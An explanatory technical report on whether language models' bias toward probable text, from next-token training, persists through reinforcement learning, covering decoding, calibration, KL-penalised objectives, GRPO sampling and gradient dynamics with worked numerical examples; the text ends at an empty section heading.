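# The preference for probable text in language models, and whether it survives reinforcement learning

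## What next-token training is and what kind of bias is at issue

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of one) that could come next. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are first trained only on this prediction task, over trillions of tokens taken largely from the web. Developers then train them further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, an automatic system scores them, and training makes some more likely and others less likely based on their scores. Researchers disagree about how much of the first stage's effect survives the later ones. Some suspect that it leaves a preference for probable text, even when the right answer to a question is an improbable string. "Preference" here describes the model's probabilities and doesn't imply that the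 model wants anything.

### Probability, loss and decoding

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of predicting the token that follows the context "So long and thanks for". The network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. With a toy vocabulary of four words, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". To write text, a program picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the network again. Next-token prediction is also called autoregression because each output becomes part of the next input.

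The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule. Multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. None of these factors exceeds one, so a longer text generally has a lower probability, and a fair comparison needs texts of similar length or an average per token. A single rare word also greatly lowers a text's probability. Replacing a token of probability .44 with one of .08 makes the whole text five and a half times less probable if the other factors stay the same.

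An answer's output probability is how likely it is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. This is different from its probability given the question. "Thirty" and "twenty-nine" may be equally good answers to questions about quantity, but "thirty" has a higher output probability because people write it more often.

Training uses the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text above continues with "all", the loss at that position is 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. The training program averages these losses over a batch of text, adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to lower the average, and moves on to more text. At every position, it gives the model the true preceding tokens, regardless of what the model would have predicted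 for them.

The next-token loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to each token that actually comes next in the training text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that these training algorithms have no way to ensure that the generated text is true. A common mistake counts in the loss each time it appears in the training text, just as a common truth does.

The trained network outputs only probabilities, so a separate rule has to pick the tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to produce generic, repetitive text. Plain random sampling picks each token with the probability the network gives it. Each odd token in the tail of the distribution is unlikely, but there are so many that together they come up often enough to spoil sentences. The usual compromise is to divide the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In the four-word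 example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to .95, which is nearly greedy. A temperature of 10 flattens the distribution, lowering the probability of "all" to .27.

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 divides the logits by 0.5, which squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. A low temperature therefore strengthens the model's existing preference for likely tokens without changing the weights. Any experiment on generated text measures the combined effect of the weights and the decoding setting.

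### From base model to finished model

Next-token training produces the base model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented the whole process for a family of open models, which few developers do. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage followed, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage with another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. For the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, these stages took about 47 days on 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine days. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data, so a base model of this generation already reflects more than ordinary human writing.

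Post-training, which is all the training done after the base model, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers continue training the model on prompts paired with good responses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with more questions about capitals, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. After fine-tuning, the model answers "Paris". Supervised fine-tuning changes which text the model learns to predict, but it is still next-token training with the same loss function.

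Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) brings in a different objective. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the standard recipe. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model, usually itself built from a language model, to predict which response people choose. They then treat the language model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible response a probability, and adjust it to maximise

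average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL term is a penalty that grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a frozen reference model, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers include it because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that moves too far from the reference model finds responses that score well but that people wouldn't rate highly. Because the reference model is a product of next-token training, the penalty pulls the policy towards a distribution shaped by that training. For the main version of InstructGPT, the developers also mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning stage, so next-token training continued during it. Many open models, including Olmo 3, use direct preference optimisation (DPO) at this stage, which trains on the preference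 pairs without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response, for example by comparing its final answer with a known answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. The most common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO with a trained reward model rather than a checking program.

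In one step of GRPO, the policy might receive the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" and generate a group of four responses, called rollouts. One ends in the correct answer, 408, and the other three end in wrong numbers.

1. The checker gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.
2. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.
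3. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollout and lowers the probability of those in the others, and a clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update.

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. Many later implementations drop the KL penalty by setting its coefficient to zero, as *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) observes. If all the rollouts in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

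The policy itself generates the rollouts, so the solutions that the checker scores depend on what the model was already likely to write. Because the checker scores only the answer, a correct solution gets the same reward whether it uses stock phrases or unusual ones.

Training recipes have since grown more complicated. Lambert describes several 2026 models whose developers fine-tune one model, turn copies of it into specialists with extensive reinforcement learning, and then train a single final model to imitate the specialists on text the final model generates. The share of computing power used for reinforcement learning has also risen. Lambert puts it at about 5 per cent for DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous in 2025. R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 processor-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining.

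### The hypothesis

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that one can predict where a system will do badly from the task that shaped it. Their analogy is the human spine, which causes trouble when we walk upright because it evolved for life on four legs. Language models are shaped by next-word prediction, and the researchers expected to find traces of it, the "embers" of the title, even in tasks unrelated to prediction. They left instruction tuning for later work, reasoning that the next-word phase is much longer and so probably matters more.

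OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, made that omission harder to justify. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning to produce a chain of thought, a series of written steps, before its answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 still did better when the correct answer was probable text, and they suggested two possible reasons. The first is general. Any system optimised for statistical prediction should be "biased toward high-probability text" when it generates text, including a hidden chain of thought. The second is specific to reasoning. If the system in effect chooses among several chains of thought, it may favour one that leads to a more probable answer, because such an answer looks more plausible. That choice could introduce a bias towards probable text or add to an existing one.

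Both are conjectures, because OpenAI had not published how o1 works. McCoy and colleagues could see only the length of o1's chains of thought. They inferred that o1 had gone through extensive next-word training, and they assumed that it chooses between chains in a meaningful sense.

The hypothesis is also comparative, in that it holds that improbable answers are harder for these models than probable ones, not that models cannot produce them. A high score on a difficult benchmark is therefore only weak evidence against it, and accuracy cannot test it on a task where a model makes no mistakes. The underlying reason is Bayesian. When a model is uncertain which answer fits the question, it relies on how common each answer is in general, so a less uncertain model should show a smaller effect.

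If the preference for probable text depends mainly on the length of next-word training, as the 2023 paper supposed, it should fade as developers shift computing power to later stages such as reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning starts from the base model's distribution and samples from it. If that matters more, a larger share of computing power for reinforcement learning need not remove the preference, and could even strengthen it.

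### Three meanings of "bias"

Suppose that an opening in the training text is followed by a common word 70 per cent of the time and by a rarer word 30 per cent of the time. A model that gives the two words probabilities of .70 and .30 reproduces these frequencies, which is exactly what minimises the cross-entropy loss. This report calls that behaviour frequency matching. It can be called a bias towards the common word, but there may be nothing wrong with it where a request has many acceptable answers.

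Probability sensitivity, by contrast, occurs when a question has one right answer but the model's response is still influenced by how common that response is in general text. In 2023, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the letters in strings. It answered 30 for a string of 30 letters and also for a string of 29, and the number 30 occurs far more often than 29 in ordinary text. They set the temperature to zero, so the model always gave the most probable answer, even if that answer was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. The hypothesis about o1 concerns this bias and the related tendency to do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones.

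A model can also produce common text more often than it appears in the training text, which is called amplification. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 turns the 70/30 split into roughly 84/16, and greedy decoding turns it into 100/0. Further training can also change the weights so that the split is more lopsided than 70/30 even at a temperature of 1. In the extreme form of amplification, called mode collapse, nearly all the probability falls on a few responses. Detecting amplification requires comparing the model with its training text or with an earlier version of the model.

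Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for another. A model could match the frequencies of its training text perfectly and still count letters without error, because the string in the prompt determines the answer. Amplification can even raise accuracy when the common answer is correct. A study that finds less varied output after reinforcement learning has shown amplification relative to the earlier model, but a separate test is needed to show that the model does worse when the correct answer is rare.

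Social bias, which covers stereotypes, abuse and worse treatment of some groups of people, is mostly a different subject. McCoy and colleagues list it separately from sensitivity to output probability. The two overlap when frequency in the training text produces a stereotype. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model that sees many sentences like "The professor said that he" may come to associate professors only with men.

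### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can show that a preference follows from stated assumptions, but not that real training meets them. Tests of finished models, and of the text that deployed models write, can show that a preference exists, but seldom which training stage or decoding setting produced it. Training experiments can isolate a cause. For example, in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered a model's probability of producing a film quotation before reinforcement learning began. But such experiments use tasks far simpler than full-scale training. Comparisons of open models before and after reinforcement learning are more realistic, but their causes are harder to separate. Studies of the reward show in which direction it pushes a policy, but don't prove that the policy moves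 that way. A remedy that works proves that developers can reduce the preference, but is weaker evidence about where it came from.

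## Theory: why likelihood training favours probable text

### The Bayesian argument

Rot-13 is a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. To decode a message, a language model has to find the output with the highest probability given the input. McCoy and colleagues rewrote that probability using Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) ÷ P(input)

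P(input) is the same for every candidate answer, so the most probable answer is the one with the highest P(input | output) × P(output). The likelihood, P(input | output), is the probability that a given sentence would have produced this ciphertext. The prior, P(output), is the sentence's output probability.

A sentence has only one encoding in rot-13, so the true likelihood is one for the correct decoding and zero for everything else, and the prior should make no difference. But a trained network only approximates the likelihood and rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. Several decodings therefore remain possible, and the prior helps determine which one the model outputs. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence containing the unusual name "Annathon", it wrote "Annabeth" instead.

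Suppose the correct decoding is an unusual sentence that differs by one word from a much more common one.

| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decoding | 10⁻¹² | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Near miss, cipher poorly learned | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Near miss, cipher better learned | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001 | 10⁻¹³ |

If the model has learned the cipher poorly, it favours the near miss by about 11 to 1, even though the correct sentence fits the ciphertext 90 times better. If further training cuts the near miss's likelihood to 0.0001, the model favours the correct sentence by 9 to 1, although the near miss is still a thousand times more common in general. But if the correct sentence had a prior of 10⁻¹⁴, the model would still favour the near miss by 11 to 1. So as models get better at a task, researchers may need to test rarer answers to detect the effect.

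McCoy and colleagues argue that a system that solves the training problem well should behave as if it weighed a likelihood and a prior. They don't claim that a language model actually computes either one. Their argument therefore predicts the direction of errors, but not the size of the effect in any particular model.

Relying on the prior can make a decoder more accurate. If most enciphered messages are ordinary sentences, a decoder will be right more often if it guesses an ordinary sentence when the answer is uncertain. It will make more errors on unusual messages, but a test made up mostly of ordinary ones would barely reveal them.

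### Rare strings and rare tasks

Rarity also affects how well a model learns. Rot-13 is about 60 times more common in internet text than rot-2, which shifts letters by two places and is no harder to apply. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to do better on rot-13, having trained on far more examples of it. The same applies to individual strings, since training data is more likely to contain the enciphered form of "time" than that of "emit", although the two words have the same letters.

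*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) estimates a minimum error rate for base models on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should be expected to give false answers on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts. The argument builds on an estimator devised by Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample estimates the total probability of the items missing from the sample. A model can only guess at those missing items.

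This analysis assumes that every date is equally likely to be correct, so the errors come entirely from the rarity of the question, not from a preference for common answers over rare ones. The result holds for any system that fits the distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time. The Bayesian argument is equally general because it doesn't assume that the model writes from left to right. "Autoregression" may therefore be too narrow a name for the cause.

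McCoy and colleagues expected the probability of the output to matter more than that of the input. A rare input makes errors more likely only if the task depends on what the model learned from that particular input, as when it has to recall a person's birthday from their name. Errors also become more likely in those cases when the output is rare, but a rare output has the same effect whenever the model is unsure of the answer, which is far more common.

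Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places through the 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. GPT-4 decoded ciphertext into common sentences with 51 per cent accuracy, but encoded common sentences with only 21 per cent accuracy. English is the probable string in both tasks, as the output when decoding and the input when encoding, so GPT-4's accuracy depended more on whether the output was probable than on whether the input was.

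However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the prior from the effect of practice, because ciphertext is both improbable as text and something the model has had little practice writing. The same problem affects most tests that compare common answers with rare ones.

### Is the preference inherent in the loss?

The cross-entropy loss doesn't favour overuse of common text. As *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the expected loss is the sum of two terms:

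cross-entropy = entropy of the true distribution + KL(true distribution ‖ model)

Training can't change the entropy term. The KL term measures how far the model is from the true distribution, and it is zero only when the two match. A perfect model sampled at temperature 1 would therefore show frequency matching and no amplification. On a question with one right answer, it would give that answer probability 1, however rare the answer was.

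Real models aren't perfect, but Kalai and colleagues showed that even an imperfect one should avoid a simple kind of overuse. Take all the texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor s, and rescale everything so that the total is one again. At s = 1, the slope of the loss is

(model's total probability for these texts) − (their share of the training distribution)

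Suppose the model gives these texts 60 per cent of its probability, but they make up only 50 per cent of the training distribution. The slope is 0.10, so reducing s slightly would lower the loss. If the network can represent this simple correction, training should find it. At a minimum of the loss, the model's probabilities then match the actual frequencies on average, which is a limited form of calibration.

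Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested a related prediction about the meanings of answers. They sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped those that meant the same thing, and checked whether the largest group's share of responses matched how often that group was right. The two nearly always matched for base models that answered in a word or a sentence, in models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters.

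Base models were no longer well calibrated when they worked through mathematics problems step by step. On grade-school problems, their most frequent answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the alternatives. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that calibration could fail here, because their theory requires that the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. Their theory also doesn't guarantee calibration for models trained on objectives other than cross-entropy, which include reinforcement learning with or without a KL penalty. Many of the post-trained models they tested were overconfident.

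These results are evidence against the idea that next-token training makes a model overuse common answers in general, but they are compatible with probability sensitivity, because a calibrated model can still do much worse on rare answers. For example, if a model can't distinguish a string of 29 letters from one of 30, and 90 per cent of such strings in its training text have 30 letters, it minimises its loss by giving "30" a probability of .9 and "29" a probability of .1, whichever string it sees.

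At a temperature of 1, this model is perfectly calibrated. It answers "30" exactly as often as "30" is the right answer in its training text, yet it gets 90 per cent of the 30-letter strings right and only 10 per cent of the 29-letter ones. With greedy decoding, the model gets every 30-letter string right and every 29-letter string wrong, and its overall accuracy rises from 82 to 90 per cent. The loss thus encourages a model to rely on frequency wherever it can't tell the possible answers apart. Whether this reliance is "inherent" depends on how much uncertainty remains after training.

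Real models also underestimate the probability of rare text. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, used an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute. They trained a GPT-2 model on English sentences and treated its output distribution as the language. They then trained new models on a million sequences sampled from it and compared the new models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 other sequences.

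The new models gave these unseen sequences too little probability, and the shortfall was worst for the rarest. At least some of the missing probability went to ill-formed sequences, and none went to the most common ones. More training data reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Underestimating rare text is a different fault from overusing common text, but it could have a similar effect. If the correct answer is rare and a wrong one is common, underestimating the correct answer favours the wrong one, just as overestimating the wrong one would. The experiment used small models and didn't test them on questions, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

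### What decoding adds

Text that base models write at a temperature of 1 is usually too improbable. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to their own continuations and to human ones. It tested four families of models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopaedia articles, stories and code. The models' text was less probable than the human text, and the gap widened as the text went on. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had already documented this drift in GPT-2 and an older type of network.

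The likely cause is that errors accumulate. Once the model samples a token it has hardly seen in training, that token becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Greater scale helps very little with prose. At the rate Cao and colleagues estimated, cutting the error to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much data. A low average loss doesn't guarantee that the accumulated error stays small either, because the worst-case bound in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* grows with the length of the text.

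Developers counter this drift by suppressing improbable tokens, which causes much of the preference for common text. They can lower the temperature or use nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Cao and colleagues found that lower temperatures made the models' text more probable but also reduced the probability of human text, a sign of lost variety. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had the same two effects, and the largest tuned models' text became more probable than human text. By that measure, the finished models show amplification, although the size of the effect varied between model families.

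*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that searching for the most probable text can make a language model repeat itself or stop immediately. The paper studied beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. In one example, GPT-2 had to continue a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With 32 partial texts, beam search produced the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, the output ended immediately. The repetition occurs partly because each time a phrase is repeated, another repetition becomes more probable.

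Shorter texts are generally more probable, which favours stopping immediately. In machine translation, the most probable output is often the empty string, according to *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022).

Even a perfect model's most probable text can be nothing like its usual output. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But 100 heads almost never comes up, because there are so many sequences with roughly 60 heads that together they are far more probable. Text behaves similarly. The most probable text has the lowest information content, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) proposed that text seems human when its information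 content is instead close to the average for human language.

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) thought decoding was only part of the problem and blamed the likelihood objective. They took a model's top prediction at each position in a body of human text. The predictions included 11,600 different tokens, compared with 18,900 in the text. The model predicted a token from the preceding 128 words 62 per cent of the time, while the human writers repeated one 49 per cent of the time.

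These figures are weaker evidence than they look because they count only the model's top predictions, which are the tokens greedy decoding would pick. Even a perfect model would appear to overproduce common words. The paper's stronger evidence is that adding a penalty on repeated tokens made the model's text less repetitive without worsening its average fit to human text. Two models with about the same loss can evidently differ quite a bit in how repetitive they are under greedy decoding.

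The effect of favouring probable text also depends on whether a method favours probable tokens or probable responses, and the two can push a model in opposite directions. Suppose a response can begin with A, which has a probability of .6, or B, which has a probability of .4. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, but only one follows B. Each response that starts with A then has a probability of .06, and the one that starts with B has a probability of .4. A temperature of 0.5, applied token by token, raises the chance of A from .6 to .69. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and rescaling them raises the chance of B from .4 to .82.

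### When probable answers are right

If correct responses tended to be more probable than incorrect ones, favouring probable responses would do little harm. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) examined whether they are, using eight decoding methods, models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, and six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, code and instruction following. They measured sequence probability, the probability of a whole response given the question.

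Across questions in the same benchmark, a more probable response was usually more likely to be correct. The link was strongest on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The clearest exception was instruction following, where the base models' more probable responses were less likely to be correct. The choice of decoding method made little difference to these results. The link between probability and correctness may arise because sequence probability partly reflects how easy a question is for the model.

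Among responses to the same question, the link between probability and correctness mostly disappeared. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.25 and ranked them by probability. The correlation was negative as often as it was positive, and it averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500. A simple majority vote mostly did better than a vote that gave more probable responses extra weight.

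For decoding, the relevant comparison is between responses to the same question. Suppose a program samples whole responses in proportion to their probability raised to a power α. As α rises, accuracy on a question changes at a rate equal to the covariance between correctness and log-probability among the responses to that question. If the covariance is zero, favouring probable responses does not improve accuracy, and if it is negative, accuracy falls. In the experiments, decoding methods could almost always be adjusted to produce more probable responses, but doing so was about as likely to lower accuracy as to raise it. No method reliably beat ordinary low-temperature sampling on all the benchmarks.

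This is only indirect evidence about probability sensitivity, because sequence probability, unlike output probability, depends on the question and on the wording of the whole response. Zenn and Geiping also didn't vary how common the correct answers were. They drew the 32 responses at a low temperature, so the sample contained few improbable ones, which may have weakened any correlation.

They did find that the correlation within a question tended to be more positive the more often the model answered that question correctly. The cipher example suggests that this is because favouring probable responses strengthens whichever answer is already ahead. Squaring the probabilities turns the correct sentence's lead of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1, but it also turns the near miss's lead of 11 to 1 into more than 120 to 1.

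## Theory: how reinforcement learning can keep or strengthen the preference

Reinforcement learning should sometimes remove the preference for probable text that next-token training left behind, because it rewards a response for being correct or well liked, not for resembling existing text. If a common answer is wrong and the model occasionally produces the right one, training moves probability from the wrong answer to the right one. But the model starts from the base model's probabilities, and these affect the KL penalty, which rollouts are sampled and the size of each update. These effects arise even if the reward doesn't favour probable text.

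### What the KL penalty preserves

For a single prompt, let p(y) be the policy's probability of response y, q(y) the reference model's probability and R(y) the reward. The KL-penalised objective is

Σ p(y) × [R(y) − β log(p(y) ÷ q(y))]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because R(y) equals β log exp(R(y) ÷ β). Now define a new distribution

G(y) = q(y) × exp(R(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective becomes

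β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ G)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is G. The formula for G has the same form as the Bayesian formula for the cipher, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. The paper *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* takes its title from this resemblance.

Dividing G for one response by G for another removes Z:

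new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential is one and their relative odds don't change. A correct answer that was a thousand times less probable than another correct answer stays a thousand times less probable, even if the penalty is weakened. To become equally probable, the rarer answer would need a reward higher by β × ln 1000, or about 6.9β.

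A checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one easily produces that gap. At the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, 6.9β is only 0.28, and a full point of reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by about 72 billion. So the best policy would nearly always make a rare correct answer more probable than a common wrong one. An answer's probability here is the total over every chain of thought that leads to it. The reference model matters more when rewards differ by less. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, one response has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1 but is nearly seven times less probable under the reference model. The better response becomes the more probable one only if β is below about 0.13.

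Rare answers fare worse at the optimum when the model can't tell two cases apart. The earlier model confuses strings of 29 and 30 letters and answers "30" 90 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the strings in reinforcement learning also have 30 letters, "30" earns 0.9 on average and "29" earns 0.1. With β at 0.04, that gap raises the odds of "30" from 9 to 1 to about four billion to one. Next-token training taught this model to match the frequencies of the two answers, but reinforcement learning would make it answer "30" practically every time. If the two lengths were equally common in reinforcement learning, both answers would earn 0.5 and the odds would stay at 9 to 1. The rare answer benefits only if the model learns to tell the strings apart, which would raise the model's average reward to 1.

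Whether the optimum counts as mode collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues count a distribution as diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. By that standard, a reference model with odds of 1000 to 1 between two correct answers produces a collapsed optimum, but one with odds of 60 to 40 doesn't. They also point out that when β is small, small differences in reward change the probabilities enormously. With β at 0.001, a response that scores 0.1 higher than an equally probable rival becomes about 10⁴³ times more probable. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, by contrast, use a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness to avoid mode collapse. The two positions are compatible in the sense that G gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference model could produce, though that probability may be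 tiny, such as one in a billion.

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls the same optimum a "reinforcement bias", because a correct response gains probability in proportion to what it had before. If one correct response starts at 60 per cent and another at 10 per cent, the first gains six times as much. These proportional gains keep the odds between the two at 6 to 1, so they don't amplify the preference for the first. The whole distribution does become narrower, because wrong responses lose their probability.

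The theory above describes a perfectly optimised policy, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) showed that common training code doesn't optimise the intended objective. A program can't sum the KL divergence over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from the rollouts. GRPO puts that estimate directly into the loss, and the resulting gradient leaves out how changing the policy changes which responses it samples. With the simplest estimator, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so on average the penalty has no effect. GRPO uses a different estimator, whose gradient is biased but not zero.

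GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may in effect penalise the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(reference model ‖ policy). The optimum is then q(y) × β ÷ (Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward. Equally rewarded responses still keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so this result holds whichever penalty the code applies.

### What never gets sampled

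If a response has probability p, a group of K rollouts contains it K × p times on average. Suppose a model produces a particular correct solution on 0.48 per cent of its attempts. A group of 8 rollouts has about a 3.8 per cent chance of containing that solution, and a group of 64 has about a 27 per cent chance. A solution with a probability of 60 per cent appears in almost every group of 8.

A response that the model doesn't sample during training earns no reward, however good it is. Its probability can also fall, because probabilities sum to one and training raises those of the responses that the model did sample. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* describes this as a "selection bias" in which the more probable a correct response is at the start, the more likely training is to raise its probability further.

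Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, say that a solution with a probability well below 1/K receives almost no direct reinforcement, and they describe its loss as irreversible. "Irreversible" is a little too strong for a real language model, because training usually returns to a question. If the probability of the solution in the example stayed the same, 20 visits with groups of 8 would give it a better than even chance of appearing at least once. An update on one question also changes the model's answers to others, so training on easier problems can make a rare method more common. The sampling argument alone shows that learning will be slow and uneven, but it doesn't show that learning must fail.

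The KL penalty doesn't solve this problem either. It can slow the fall in probability of a solution that the reference model sometimes produced, but it provides no information about whether the solution was correct. The optimum G depends on the rewards of all responses, including those that may never appear in training.

### What the gradient does to a rare correct answer

Sampling would matter less if every group were very large, but the usual update rule would still favour probable responses because of how the softmax turns logits into probabilities.

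Suppose a model chooses directly among a few complete answers, each with its own logit. The gradient of the average reward tells training to change each logit by

probability × (reward − average reward)

The first factor appears because the same change in a logit moves more probability when the answer is already fairly common, and steepest ascent makes its largest changes where they raise the average reward fastest.

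Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to answer A, 0.1 to answer B and 0.3 to answer C, and only A and B are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.7. In one gradient step of size 1, A's logit rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, B's rises by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and C's falls by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. After the softmax, B is less probable than before, even though it is correct and its logit rose.

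| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 6 to 1 |
| One ordinary gradient step | 0.675 | 0.097 | 0.228 | 7 to 1 |
| One natural gradient step | 0.740 | 0.123 | 0.136 | 6 to 1 |
| KL optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.810 | 0.135 | 0.055 | 6 to 1 |

The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes rather than how much the logits change. In this simple setting, that cancels the probability factor, so each logit moves by its answer's reward minus the average reward. Equally rewarded answers therefore keep the same odds relative to each other. *LAD* (2026) proposes a training target of this form, which multiplies each response's old probability by an exponential of its advantage.

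If training continues in very small ordinary steps, B falls further behind A. By the time C has fallen to 1 per cent, A has about 96 per cent and B about 3, so the odds of A over B have risen from 6 to 1 to more than 30 to 1. Perfectly optimising the reward under a very weak KL penalty would also remove C, but would leave B with 14 per cent. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast the probabilities move in ordinary training but not their direction, because it scales all the updates for a question equally.

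A rare correct answer doesn't always lose probability. Suppose the correct answers A and B start at 0.3 and 0.1, and the wrong answer C starts at 0.6. One ordinary step raises B to 0.113, because C loses enough probability for both correct answers to gain. A still gains more than B, so the odds of A to B rise from 3:1 to 3.4:1.

The same arithmetic applies to probability sensitivity. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong. If the right answer starts with a probability of 10 per cent, ordinary gradient ascent needs the equivalent of about 7 steps of size 1 to raise it to 50 per cent. If the right answer starts at 0.1 per cent, about 500 steps are needed. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces these figures to roughly 3 and 32, and the natural gradient reduces them to about 2 and 7. All three methods eventually learn the right answer in this example,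 but if training stops at a fixed time, questions whose right answers started with a low probability are the most likely to remain unlearned.

These figures assume the exact average update and a separate logit for each answer. A real model shares its weights across all answers and builds each answer from many tokens. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) also attributes some of the concentration of probability to GRPO's use of a single advantage for the whole rollout. When a rollout is correct, training reinforces its incidental phrasing along with the step that solved the problem.

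The paper gives two other causes. It argues that the clipping rule favours increases in probability over decreases. It also points to GRPO's KL penalty, which mainly pushes tokens back up when they fall below their reference probability. On this account, the penalty can help to restore text that was likely under the reference model.

### How punishing one token can favour another

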